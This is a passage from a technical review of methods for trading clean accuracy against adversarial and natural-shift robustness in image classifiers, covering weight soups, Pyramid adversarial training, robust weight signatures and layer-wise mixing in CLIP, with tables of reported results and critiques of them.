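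Choosing β for each text adds another 1.0 points of accuracy on clean texts and 4.7 on attacked ones. This choice helps more when the defender prepares for several attacks. With adapters for three kinds of attack instead of one, the plain average's accuracy on clean texts falls from 90.6% to 76.4%, while Adapters Mixup stays at 91.6%.

However, the rule assumes that attacked inputs make the clean model uncertain. Bai and colleagues note that normally trained image classifiers under attack are often highly confident in their wrong answers, sometimes more so than in correct answers on clean images. The rule would then use the clean token for attacked images, even though that token has no defence against them. Even with text, an attacker who knows the rule could look for changes that keep the clean model confident.

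Choosing β per input also loses the soup's speed advantage, because the model has to run with each adapter to measure the entropies before running with the mixture. Nguyen and Le suggest using the clean adapter alone whenever β is above a threshold. In a test where 15% of the texts were attacked, a threshold of 0.4 lowered overall accuracy from 88.3% to 85.6% and missed a quarter of the attacked texts.

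## Choosing the mixture for a particular natural shift

In the token soups, the best share of the clean token depended on the test set: 0 for Conflict Stimuli, 0.5 for ImageNet-R and 1 for ImageNet-A. Someone who knows what kind of images a classifier will be used on can therefore choose the mixture to suit them. Croce and colleagues developed a procedure for doing this with mixtures of whole networks. It requires some labelled images of the new kind, but no further training once the ingredient networks are trained.

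### Searching a grid of mixtures

The ingredients are four ViT-B16 networks: θ_∞ and its copies fine-tuned for ℓ2 attacks, for ℓ1 attacks and for clean images. Each candidate is a soup

$$\theta = w_\infty\theta_\infty + w_2\,\theta_{\infty\to2} + w_1\,\theta_{\infty\to1} + w_{\text{n}}\,\theta_{\infty\to\text{nominal}}$$

whose four weights sum to one. Each weight can take ten values, from −0.4 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2.

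Croce and colleagues count 460 such mixtures, but their description gives 480. If each of the four weights is −0.4 + 0.2k, with k a whole number from 0 to 9, the weights sum to 1 when the values of k sum to 13, which can happen in C(16,3) − 4·C(6,3) = 560 − 80 = 480 ways. Only 56 of these mixtures have no negative weight, so most of them are extrapolations.

For each of the eight test sets, they drew 1,000 images at random and measured every candidate's accuracy on them. They used all 1,280 images of Conflict Stimuli, and for ImageNet-C they combined the results for every corruption and severity. The search takes little compute compared with training. Scoring 480 mixtures on 1,000 images takes 480,000 runs of the network, while a single epoch of training on ImageNet takes about 1.28 million, each followed by a gradient computation that takes more compute than the run itself.

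They then picked eight dataset-specific soups (the best for each test set) and the single soup with the best average over all eight sets. The table gives the accuracy of these soups on the full test sets. The last column shows the best of the five other single networks in the comparison: the nominal and adversarially trained networks, the masked autoencoder, AdvProp and Pyramid-AT.

| Test set | Soup chosen for this set | Single soup for all sets | Best other single network |
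| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 82.29% | 82.49% | 83.39% (AdvProp) |
| ReaL | 87.89% | 87.85% | 88.06% (AdvProp) |
| V2 | 71.95% | 71.99% | 73.17% (AdvProp) |
| A | 38.27% | 34.31% | 37.92% (masked autoencoder) |
| R | 56.39% | 53.84% | 55.76% (adversarially trained) |
| Sketch | 40.73% | 39.84% | 40.11% (adversarially trained) |
| Conflict Stimuli | 67.03% | 38.52% | 59.45% (adversarially trained) |
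| C | 69.34% | 66.82% | 70.39% (AdvProp) |
| Mean | 64.24% | 59.46% | 63.53% |

The mean of 64.24% is far above that of any single network in the comparison, but it combines results from eight different networks, each tested only on the set it was chosen for. This is presumably why Croce and colleagues print the figure in brackets.

The single soup scores 59.46%, higher than the nominal network (55.84%), Pyramid-AT (58.86%) and an ensemble of the nominal and adversarially trained networks (58.99%). It scores lower than AdvProp (60.14%) and an ensemble of its own four ingredients (60.02%), which takes four times as much computation per image. The token soup scores higher than all of these, at 61.23%.

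Compared with the nominal network, the single soup gains between five and eight points on each of A, R, Sketch and Conflict Stimuli, and loses only 0.15 points on ImageNet. Mixing may not account for all of the gain. The nominal copy in the soup started out as an adversarially trained network, which could by itself make it better on natural shifts. With the token soups, the clean mode alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Croce and colleagues show that the best soups beat every ingredient on all sets except ImageNet, using the images from the search. However, each of these soups was chosen as the best of 480 candidates on those same images, which gives it an advantage there, and the comparison on the full test sets leaves out the nominal copy.

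### Training one network for natural shifts

Pyramid-AT takes the opposite approach. Instead of adjusting a model to a known shift, it trains one network to do better on many shifts at once. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, started from a weakness of ordinary attacks as training material. An attacker who may change every pixel freely by a large amount can destroy the object in the picture. Making the whole picture brighter is also a large change, but it leaves the object recognisable. They therefore let the attacker make large changes only to coarse blocks of the image:

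$$x_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \sum_{s\in\{32,16,1\}} m_s\,\delta_s\Big), \qquad \|\delta_s\|_\infty \le 6/255$$

Here δ_s is constant on each s-by-s pixel square, and the multipliers m_s are 20, 10 and 1. The attacker can shift each 32-by-32 square by up to 120/255, each 16-by-16 square by up to another 60/255, and each pixel by up to another 6/255. The outer clipping keeps the result a valid image.

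The attack pushes the network towards a random label. When Herrmann and colleagues instead raised the loss on the true label, the network learned to recognise the attack and did better on attacked images than on clean ones. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Training usually applies it to clean images but not to attacked ones, so attacked images update the whole network and clean images only part of it. Pyramid-AT instead switches off the same parts for both.

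The next table shows their results for a ViT-B16 trained on ImageNet.

| Training | ImageNet | A | R | Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images only | 79.92% | 17.48% | 38.24% | 29.08% |
| With random pyramid-shaped changes | 80.06% | 19.15% | 39.78% | 30.30% |
| With ordinary pixel attacks | 80.42% | 19.15% | 45.39% | 34.40% |
| With pyramid attacks | 81.71% | 22.99% | 47.66% | 36.77% |

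Random perturbations with the same pyramid structure help little, so most of the benefit depends on the perturbations being adversarial. On renditions, ordinary pixel attacks give about three quarters of the gain. The pyramid structure matters more for clean images and ImageNet-A, where pixel attacks give less than a third of the gain.

When Croce and colleagues trained Pyramid-AT with a stronger recipe of their own, its advantage over nominal training shrank to 0.50 points on ImageNet and 3.84 on ImageNet-R. Part of the original gain may therefore have made up for a weaker baseline. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) shortens training by using one perturbation for all images and updating it during normal training. In one comparison, this variant took 26.6 hours and raised accuracy by 1.97 points, while the original method with a one-step attack took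 36.5 hours and raised it by 0.62.

Pyramid-AT can be used without images from the new shift or knowledge of which shift is coming. But it produces one fixed compromise, and the grid search shows how much the best compromise can vary between shifts.

### What the best mixtures contain

Croce and colleagues looked at the weights of the five best soups for each test set. On ImageNet, ReaL, V2, A and C, the nominal copy dominates, with a weight of 0.8 or 1. On R, Sketch and Conflict Stimuli, θ_∞ has the most influence. This matches the pattern of gains and losses from adversarial training described at the start, except that the robust networks contribute even to the mostly nominal soups. The soup with the best average has similar positive weights for the nominal copy and θ_∞.

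The mixtures for Conflict Stimuli are unusual, because all five give the nominal copy a weight of −0.4. The weights of the other three networks then sum to 1.4. If θ_rob is the average of those three in the same proportions, the soup is

$$1.4\,\theta_{\text{rob}} - 0.4\,\theta_{\infty\to\text{nominal}} = \theta_{\text{rob}} + 0.4\,(\theta_{\text{rob}}-\theta_{\infty\to\text{nominal}})$$

The mixture with a weight of −0.4 starts from a robust network and moves further away from the nominal one. Croce and colleagues suggest that this reduces the texture bias from nominal training and strengthens the robust networks' reliance on shape. Since −0.4 is the lowest weight in the grid, a more negative weight might work even better.

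On ImageNet-C, the best mixture depends on the corruption and its severity. For both pixelation and JPEG compression, weight shifts away from the nominal copy as severity increases, towards the ℓ1-robust network for pixelation and θ_∞ for JPEG compression. A plausible reason is that pixelation changes smooth areas very little but can change pixels near edges a lot, as an ℓ1 attack can. JPEG compression spreads smaller errors over much of the picture, which is closer to an ℓ∞ attack. Croce and colleagues conclude that choosing a soup for each corruption and severity could further raise accuracy on ImageNet-C. A user would then also need to know how badly the images are damaged.

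They also repeated the search with robust ingredients fine-tuned at smaller attack radii, keeping the same nominal copy. The table lists the mean for the single soup, then the results for the dataset-specific soups.

| Radii of the robust ingredients | Single soup, mean | Specific soups, mean | V2 | R | Conflict Stimuli | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 59.46% | 64.24% | 71.95% | 56.39% | 67.03% | 69.34% |
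| Half | 59.10% | 62.83% | 72.34% | 53.80% | 62.19% | 69.44% |
| Quarter | 59.01% | 62.59% | 72.21% | 54.00% | 59.22% | 69.49% |

Smaller radii lose between two and eight points on renditions and Conflict Stimuli and gain at most 0.4 points on V2 and C. Croce and colleagues propose including networks trained at several radii in the same soup. That might combine the advantages, but it probably wouldn't add much on V2 and C, where the gains are so small.

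### Tuning the radius of one model

Adjusting the radius used in adversarial training can be an alternative to mixing weights. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, noted that earlier studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps against noise, blur and similar damage. They found that, with a suitable radius, it improved both accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. It also worked better than adding Gaussian noise to the training images. They tested on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

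The radius of 4/255 may therefore have been too large for ImageNet-C, where the adversarially trained ViT-B16 lost nine points. But smaller radii barely improved the soups there, perhaps because a soup with a large nominal share already resembles a network trained at a small radius. The search could get a similar effect by raising the nominal share, whatever radius was used to train the robust ingredients.

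The proportions of a soup are easier to adjust than the perturbation radius, because a new soup only has to be tested and doesn't require the additional adversarial training run that each new radius does.

### How much of the gain comes from knowing the shift

The dataset-specific soups had the advantage of using labelled images from the test set's own distribution, which none of the other models had. Even without mixing, someone who used such images to correctly choose between the nominal and adversarially trained networks for each set would have a mean of 61.15%, about five points more than either network alone. Choosing the best of the five ready-made networks for each set would give 63.53% (last column of the first table). Mixing therefore adds only 0.71 points over choosing the best existing network for each set.

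Conflict Stimuli accounts for all of that difference. Without it, the dataset-specific soups average 63.84% and the best ready-made networks average 64.11%. Only Conflict Stimuli shows a large gain, of 7.58 points. On ImageNet-R, the gain over the adversarially trained network is 0.63 points, although Croce and colleagues write that soups beat the closest baseline by almost 8% on stronger shifts like ImageNet-R and Conflict Stimuli.

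The token soups are a closer comparison because they too can be adjusted to each shift. Picking the best of the eleven tested proportions for each test set gives a mean of 63.45%, or 64.44% without Conflict Stimuli. On the seven sets other than Conflict Stimuli, the token soup beats the soup of whole networks on six and loses only on ImageNet-R. This comparison slightly favours the token soups and the ready-made networks, since the best of them were chosen on the full test sets instead of on 1,000 images. The advantage is probably small, because there were so few options to choose from.

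A user with 1,000 labelled images could also fine-tune a network directly on the new shift, an option Croce and colleagues don't include in their comparison. With all 1,000 classes, the user would have about one image per class, so fine-tuning might easily overfit, whereas the grid search adjusts only three independent numbers.

### How reliable the choice is

A score near 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The highest score among 480 candidates therefore partly reflects luck, and the search can pick a slightly inferior soup. This happened on ImageNet itself, where the chosen soup scores 82.29% on the full test set while the single soup, which was also a candidate, scores 82.49%. The gap was larger with half-size radii, at 81.85% for the chosen soup and 82.66% for the single soup.

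Such mistakes usually make little difference, because many mixtures are almost equally good. Croce and colleagues also tested the second- and third-best soups for each set, which had means of 64.16% and 63.93%, compared with 64.24% for the best. The averages of the three best single soups were within 0.02 points of each other, but the soups differed by more than three points on ImageNet-A and by almost three on Conflict Stimuli, so their averages are a poor basis for choosing between them for a particular shift.

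Luck in the search can't have inflated the reported scores much on most test sets, because the images used for the search make up only about 2% of ImageNet and Sketch, 3% of R, 10% of V2 and 13% of A. The exception is Conflict Stimuli, where the search used every image on which the chosen soup was then scored. The experiment's only large gain was on this set, so it was not measured on separate test images.

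A further experiment partly answers this objection. Croce and colleagues held out 500 images from each of ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and Conflict Stimuli. They drew between 10 and 500 of the remaining images, or up to 780 for Conflict Stimuli, chose the soup that did best on those, and tested it on the held-out images. They repeated this 50 times for each sample size. With 100 images or more, the chosen soups were consistently good. On Conflict Stimuli, all the average accuracies they plot are above 60%, while the adversarially trained network scores 59.45% on the full set. Most of the 7.58-point gain is therefore probably real, at least for this set of images.

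One hundred images are enough to choose a soup, even though each score then has a standard error of about five points. All candidates are scored on the same images, so an unusually hard sample lowers all their scores together. The search also only has to avoid the bad soups, not find the best one.

The test on Conflict Stimuli is not fully independent, however, because a random split puts images made from the same photographs on both sides. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 1,280 images combine the shapes from only 160 photographs with the textures from 48, so each shape appears eight times on average and each texture about 27 times. Three adjustable numbers are too few to memorise 160 shapes, so the overlap probably didn't inflate the result much, but it does make the score less certain. If a network always got either all or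 none of the images of a given shape right, the standard error would be 3.7 points instead of 1.3.

### What a gain on Conflict Stimuli means

On Conflict Stimuli, only the class of the shape counts as correct, not the class of the texture. A network can therefore improve its score by ignoring texture, even if it doesn't get better at recognising objects. Giving the nominal copy a negative weight might raise the score in this way.

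Kim and colleagues also question whether the pictures measure what they should. In many of them, one of the two cues is hard to see, such as the shape of a keyboard under the texture of an elephant. When 88 people were asked to identify the shapes and textures, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues also object to the common practice of limiting a network's answers to the classes in the benchmark. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape in 20% of cases with this limit, but in only 4% when they could choose from all their labels. The nominal ViT-B16's score of 30.47% suggests that the soup experiments also used the restricted list.

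Another critique, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), is that texture takes up more of the picture than shape does, and that this pushes convolutional networks towards texture answers whether or not they prefer texture in general. If the same holds for Vision Transformers, the negative nominal weight may partly correct for how the pictures were made.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are better tests of whether relying more on shape helps, because they contain pictures that people made for other purposes. The dataset-specific soups beat the adversarially trained network by 0.63 points on ImageNet-R and 0.62 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Because these datasets contain 30,000 and about 50,000 images, respectively, the gains are probably real, but they are small.

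### Choosing without labels

The search still requires someone to notice that the images have changed, collect examples and label them. Croce and colleagues suggest that future methods could choose the weights automatically and without labels. Related work on natural shifts has moved in this direction. *DaWin* (2024) mixes the original and fine-tuned versions of a CLIP model in a proportion that depends on each image or group of images, with no extra training. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) introduces MonoSoup, which sets its coefficients without data, separately for different parts of each layer. The resulting model is a better endpoint for WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

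Both methods mix networks trained for ordinary accuracy. If a nominal network were mixed with an adversarially trained one in a proportion that depended on the image, an attacker could manipulate the proportion by altering the image, as with Adapters Mixup. A soup whose proportions are chosen once, using a fixed set of images, doesn't have this weakness.

### The missing measurement under attack

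Croce and colleagues chose all these soups by accuracy on unattacked images and report no robust accuracy for any of them. Their experiments show that soups can trade clean accuracy against robustness and can adapt to natural shifts, but they don't show how much robustness a soup keeps after adapting to a shift.

The two-network mixtures allow a rough guess at how well these soups resist attacks. As the nominal share rose from 0 to 1, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from about 57% to around 10% or less. The soups for V2, A and C have nominal weights of 0.8 or 1, so they probably resist few attacks. Their nominal copy was also fine-tuned for 100 epochs instead of at most three, so it may have lost more of its original robustness. The soup with the best average should be somewhere in between, and the soups for R and Sketch probably keep more robustness. The soup for Conflict Stimuli is hard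 to predict. Moving away from the nominal network could strengthen robustness, but this soup lies well outside the region between the trained networks, and the loss under attack may rise again there.

This gap matters most for ImageNet-R. The adversarially trained network already has 55.76% accuracy there and about 57% under attack on ImageNet. The soup gains 0.63 points on ImageNet-R, but if it loses ten points of robustness, a user who cares about both would do better with the original network. The soup is the better choice if it loses no robustness.

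Work on single networks doesn't fill the gap either. Herrmann and colleagues say that adversarial robustness is not their concern. The token soups come closest, because Rebuffi and colleagues tested the same family of mixtures on natural shifts and under attack. However, they chose their best soup by its mean over the eight unattacked sets. Running the missing test on the soups of whole networks would take little compute. Attacking one soup for 40 steps on 5,000 images takes 200,000 gradient computations, less than a sixth of an epoch of ordinary training, and there are only nine soups to test.

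## Robustness as a weight difference, and the layers that carry it

A soup of fine-tuned copies is the same thing as one network plus a set of changes. Because the proportions sum to one, the four-network soups of Croce and colleagues equal

$$\theta = \theta_\infty + w_2(\theta_{\infty\to2}-\theta_\infty) + w_1(\theta_{\infty\to1}-\theta_\infty) + w_{\text{n}}(\theta_{\infty\to\text{nominal}}-\theta_\infty)$$

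Each bracket holds what one round of fine-tuning did to the weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call such a difference a task vector. If fine-tuning turns a pretrained network θ_pre into θ_ft, then

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

where θ is any network of the same architecture and λ sets the size of the step. Interpolation is the special case of one vector, added to the network at which it starts, with λ between 0 and 1:

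$$(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{nominal}} + w\,\theta_{\text{adversarial}} = \theta_{\text{nominal}} + w\,(\theta_{\text{adversarial}}-\theta_{\text{nominal}})$$

A λ below 0 or above 1 gives extrapolation. Treating the weight difference as a vector also makes it possible to add it to a network other than the two used to compute it.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs. Adding two task vectors to the pretrained model produced a single network that had, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. Adding all eight gave 91.2%. Subtracting a task's vector from their largest model lowered average accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size in every layer reduced ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left task accuracy at 60.9%,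 so the vector's direction matters as well as its length. Vectors for different tasks were close to perpendicular, which may be why they interfere so little.

### Robust weight signatures

If fine-tuning on a task leaves a usable direction in the weights, training for robustness might too. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023) tested this in *Robust Weight Signatures* for natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, but deliberately left out adversarial training.

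They start from a pretrained network θ_init and train it further in two ways, once on clean images to get θ_std and once on images with a corruption c to get θ_c. The two updates are v_base = θ_std − θ_init and v_c = θ_c − θ_init. The robust weight signature is the part of the robust update that the clean update doesn't account for:

$$\mathrm{RWS}_c = v_c - k\,v_{\text{base}}, \qquad k = \frac{v_c\cdot v_{\text{base}}}{\|v_{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

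The subtracted term is the projection of v_c on v_base. Adding α·RWS_c to θ_std then gives a patched network.

Cai and colleagues tried using the plain difference θ_c − θ_std and report that it worked badly, especially for combining corruptions. A short calculation suggests why combinations did badly. Adding n plain differences to θ_std multiplies the clean update by 1 − n(1−k). If k were 0.8, adding four differences would leave only a fifth of the clean update, whereas adding signatures leaves all of it. For a single corruption, however, the plain difference can't fail, because adding it to θ_std gives exactly θ_c.

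The pretrained start is essential. When both networks started from the same random weights, no useful signature appeared, presumably because long training moved their weights too far apart. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet worked, as did training a clean network first and fine-tuning the robust ones from it. In the second case, v_base is zero and the signature is an ordinary task vector.

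On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, the first five of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers accounted for more than 65% of the signature's norm, with each layer's change measured relative to the size of its weights. Signatures for different corruptions also differed most in these layers. Cai and colleagues therefore usually keep only the first five layers of a signature.

### What adding a signature gains

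The table gives mean accuracy over 19 corruptions at the highest severity. The signature columns give the clean-trained network's accuracy with the signature for each corruption added in turn.

| Dataset and network | Clean-trained | Signature, all layers | Signature, first five layers | One network trained on all 19 | A separate network for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 65.44% | 75.35% | 84.86% | 84.34% | 88.97% |
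| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 36.76% | 52.58% | 58.78% | 56.95% | 64.72% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 23.58% | 43.63% | 44.66% | 43.64% | 51.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 29.65% | 53.64% | 52.84% | 47.96% | 55.97% |

Using five layers gives a gain of 19 to 23 points. With VGG-16, this works better than using all layers, by more than nine points on CIFAR-10, but with ResNet-50 it works slightly worse. The last column also shows the result of applying the plain weight difference at full strength, so the projection lowers accuracy when there is one known corruption. Its benefits must come from storage and reuse. Storing nineteen signatures at reduced precision adds 20 to 40% to the storage needed for one network, while storing nineteen extra networks multiplies it by 20.

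The gains vary a lot between corruptions. On CIFAR-10, the signature for low contrast raised accuracy from 41.29% to 78.77%, while the one for JPEG compression raised it only from 80.72% to 84.26%.

Using the signatures requires someone to know which corruption is present and add the right one. The network trained on all 19 corruptions doesn't require this knowledge, so its near-tie with the signatures on VGG-16 is a good result for ordinary training. However, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 89.58%, compared with 92.59% for the clean-trained network, which the user can recover by removing the signature.

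Scaling a signature by α works as it does with soups. On CIFAR-10, the best α was 0.9 or 1 at the highest corruption severity and 0.6 at the middle one, and clean accuracy fell gradually as α rose. On Tiny-ImageNet, Cai and colleagues also added four signatures at once, for motion blur, Gaussian blur, fog and contrast. By changing their proportions, they could favour robustness to one corruption or another with little loss of accuracy on clean images, though they show this only in a plot.

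Signatures also transfer to other datasets, which interpolation between two fixed networks can't do. Signatures from CIFAR-10 raised a CIFAR-100 network from 36.76% to 55.65%, close to the 58.62% it reached with its own signatures. On Tiny-ImageNet they gave a gain of 8.65 points, less than half the 20.67 points from its own signatures. Tiny-ImageNet signatures raised an ImageNet VGG-16 from 11.14% to 17.53%, while training on corrupted images with the same compute raised it to 14.52%.

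*Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) applies the idea to quantization, the rounding of a network's weights to save memory, and offers a theory of when such borrowing works. Let ρ be the change that would make the receiving network robust and d the borrowed vector. If the loss that robustness should reduce is quadratic around ρ with Hessian H, the best multiple of d recovers a share

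$$\frac{(d^{\top}H\rho)^2}{(d^{\top}Hd)\,(\rho^{\top}H\rho)}$$

of the reduction that ρ itself would bring. This is the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with each direction weighted by how sharply the loss curves along it. A cosine of 0.5 therefore recovers a quarter.

Unweighted cosines underestimate how well the signatures transfer. For the same corruption, the signatures from CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet have cosines of about 0.3 to 0.5. Squaring these gives a predicted recovery of 9 to 25% of the gain, but the transfer recovered 42%. The prediction applies to loss rather than accuracy, and the directions that the two signatures share may matter most.

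### Replacing the modules of CLIP one by one

The most detailed layer-level study of adversarial robustness is *What Makes VLMs Robust?* by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They took the original CLIP and two versions fine-tuned on adversarial images, FARE and TeCoA. Starting at the input, they cumulatively replaced the modules of the original's image encoder with those of a robust version. The modules are compatible because both robust versions were fine-tuned from the original.

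On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 object categories, the original CLIP scored 0% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Swapping in only FARE's embedding layer, which turns image patches into tokens, raised this to 55.0%. Also swapping in the attention module from FARE's first block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the rest of the network added little.

Replacing the early layers also lowers clean accuracy, so it still trades clean accuracy for robustness. Replacing deeper layers is worse. On Flowers102, Food101 and StanfordCars, which the robust fine-tuning had not used, both clean and robust accuracy fell as more of the deeper layers came from the robust network. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting during fine-tuning on ImageNet, which they say made the deeper layers lose some of CLIP's more general knowledge.

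FARE's embedding layer passes more of the low frequencies in an image (broad shapes) and less of the high ones (fine detail). Its first attention module hardly responds to the image. The module's outputs for a random photograph and a blank white picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

The R-Adapt method builds on this by copying both effects without changing CLIP's weights. It blurs the image slightly and replaces most or all of the first attention module's output with a fixed set of numbers called the anchor. The anchor can come from the original CLIP's response to a white image, from a robust model's response, or from training on 2,000 attacked images. The table shows averages over 16 datasets.

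| Network | Clean | AutoPGD, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5% | 55.6% |
| R-Adapt, trained anchor | 67.0% | 57.2% |

These robust accuracies are hard to believe. TeCoA lost only 1.4 points under attack, whereas the adversarially trained ViT-B16 lost more than 20 at the same radius. R-Adapt without training fell to 39.2% under ordinary PGD but kept 48.4% under AutoPGD, which ought to be the stronger attack. Blurring alone raised accuracy on Caltech256 from 0% to 57.5%. An attacker who knows about the blur can use a smooth perturbation that passes through it, so blurring shouldn't protect much. Nie and colleagues don't say that they adapted the attacks to the filter.

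R-Adapt with a trained anchor kept 63.3% under an attack that uses no gradients, but that attack was weak, since it left even the original CLIP with 17.6%. The true robustness of R-Adapt is probably much lower than the table's figures. The same caution applies to the 55.0% and 80.7% from the replacement experiment, although the ranking of the layers may well hold under a better attack.

### Early layers in other networks

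*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) supports that ranking with a different method. Siddiqui and Breuel split VGG and ResNet networks at some depth, froze one side and retrained the other from scratch. Adversarially retraining the early layers of a normally trained network made it robust, but retraining the late layers did not. Retraining the first two of six modules on clean images removed the robustness of an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 and barely changed its clean accuracy. They measured robustness with 200-step PGD attacks.

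In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the middle modules mattered too. Two modules at the input may therefore not be enough for every architecture, and the CLIP result could partly reflect how much processing a Vision Transformer does in its embedding layer.

An apparent counterexample comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*. They measured how much the worst possible change to a single layer harms an adversarially trained network, limiting the change to a tenth of the layer's norm. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the most critical layer was near the output, where such a change reduced robust accuracy by 53 points. The least critical layer was in the middle, where the reduction was less than three points.

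This doesn't contradict the other results. A late layer can be easy to break even if adversarial training hardly changed it, because the output of the earlier layers has to pass through it.

Which layers carry robustness also depends on how the network is trained. Rebuffi and colleagues co-trained networks whose shared weights also learned from adversarial images. In these networks, a separate embedding layer worked no better than a separate classification token.

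### Mixing each layer in its own proportion

Uniform averaging moves every layer the same share of the way. If CLIP's early layers supply most of the robustness and its deeper ones mostly lose general knowledge, an equal average takes half of the useful change and half of the harmful one. A more flexible mixture gives each layer l its own proportion:

$$\theta_w^{(l)} = (1-w_l)\,\theta_{\text{nominal}}^{(l)} + w_l\,\theta_{\text{adversarial}}^{(l)}$$

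The replacement experiment tests only w_l values of 0 and 1, but it suggests using high values near the input and low values in deeper layers. Varying w_l by layer would probably help less in the soups of Croce and colleagues, because their networks were all trained on ImageNet and their deeper layers had less knowledge from other data to lose.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing such a mixture for both kinds of robustness. Their method, RiFT, fine-tunes only the least critical layer of an adversarially trained network on clean images. It then interpolates between that layer's old and new weights and keeps the mixture that gains the most clean accuracy while losing at most 0.1 points of accuracy under attack. The table compares RiFT with fine-tuning other layers of the ResNet-18, under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255.

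| Layers fine-tuned | Clean | Corrupted images | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.46% | 73.56% | 53.63% |
| All | 83.56% | 75.48% | 52.66% |
| Most critical | 83.36% | 75.42% | 52.48% |
| Least critical | 83.44% | 75.69% | 53.65% |
| Two least critical | 83.41% | 75.61% | 52.47% |
| Five least critical | 83.70% | 75.82% | 52.35% |

The choice of layer hardly affects the gain of about two points on clean and corrupted images, but it determines whether the network loses a point of robustness. Only the least critical layer preserved robustness along the whole interpolation path. Gains were similar with other ResNets and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, mostly between 1 and 2.5 points. However, robustness was measured with ten-step PGD, which is a mild test, and a one-point difference could change under AutoAttack.

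Adding just the next least critical layer eliminates the advantage. This counts against setting the proportions one layer at a time, because a layer that is harmless to change alone may do harm when changed with others.

No published study seems to have given every layer its own mixing proportion and measured both adversarial robustness and accuracy on natural shifts. Eleven values for each of twelve blocks would give about three trillion combinations, too many to search. But using one proportion for the early layers and another for the rest would give only 121 mixtures, about a quarter as many as in the grid search of Croce and colleagues.

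*LARV* (2026) shrinks the changes to the early layers when merging ordinary fine-tuned networks, which raised accuracy on all seven corruptions tested with each of four merging methods. This is the opposite of what the signatures suggest, probably because a signature's early layers hold a deliberate adaptation to a corruption, while the early changes in networks fine-tuned for other purposes mostly interfere with each other.

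### Why corruptions and attacks need not share a direction

Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness both seem to depend mainly on the early layers, though they may not be the same property. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) found that injecting noise into the shallow layers of VGG-16 during training helped against both attacks and corruptions, and that the deeper layers mattered less for either.

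But a layer has thousands of weights or more, so two changes to the same layer can be perpendicular. The corruption signatures are all concentrated in the same few layers, yet when Cai and colleagues compared signatures of different corruptions across datasets, the average cosines were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. By the squared-cosine rule, a vector with a cosine in that range would recover 1 to 4% of the gain. Nobody appears to have computed the cosine between a corruption signature and an adversarial weight difference.

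The accuracies are also evidence against a single direction. Corruption signatures are designed to raise accuracy on corrupted images, whereas adversarial training lowered the ViT-B16's score on ImageNet-C by nine points. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained ResNets on pictures of five kinds of animals with various perturbations, and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They did find families of related perturbations among the natural ones. Training on defocus blur, for instance, raised the share of accuracy that a network kept under glass blur from 74% to 98%.

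An adversarial weight difference might belong to one of these families and not to others. FARE's embedding layer suppresses fine detail, which should help against noise. The signature for impulse noise similarly leads the patched network to pick up fewer high-frequency features. The signature for low contrast instead makes the network more sensitive to edges, and Zhu and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks do particularly badly on contrast and fog. So the adversarial direction could plausibly point partly towards the noise signatures and partly away from the contrast signature, in which case a single mixing proportion can't work well for both noise and low contrast.

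## Mixing original and adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models

CLIP is the image-text model used with WiSE-FT. Researchers usually make it robust by fine-tuning the original on attacked images, so the original and robust versions share a starting point and form a ready-made pair for interpolation. CLIP has an image encoder that turns pictures into vectors and a text encoder that does the same for captions. Most methods fine-tune only the image encoder, so mixing the two versions only requires averaging their image encoders.

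CLIP picks the class whose caption vector is closest to the picture's vector. New classes need only new captions, so the same mixed model can classify flowers, cars or satellite images without further training. An ImageNet classifier would need a new final layer for each set of classes. Testing on many datasets is important because fine-tuning on one dataset can reduce accuracy on others.

The robust copy comes from a non-robust original, which is the reverse of the order that Croce and colleagues used, and the harder one.

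### TeCoA and FARE

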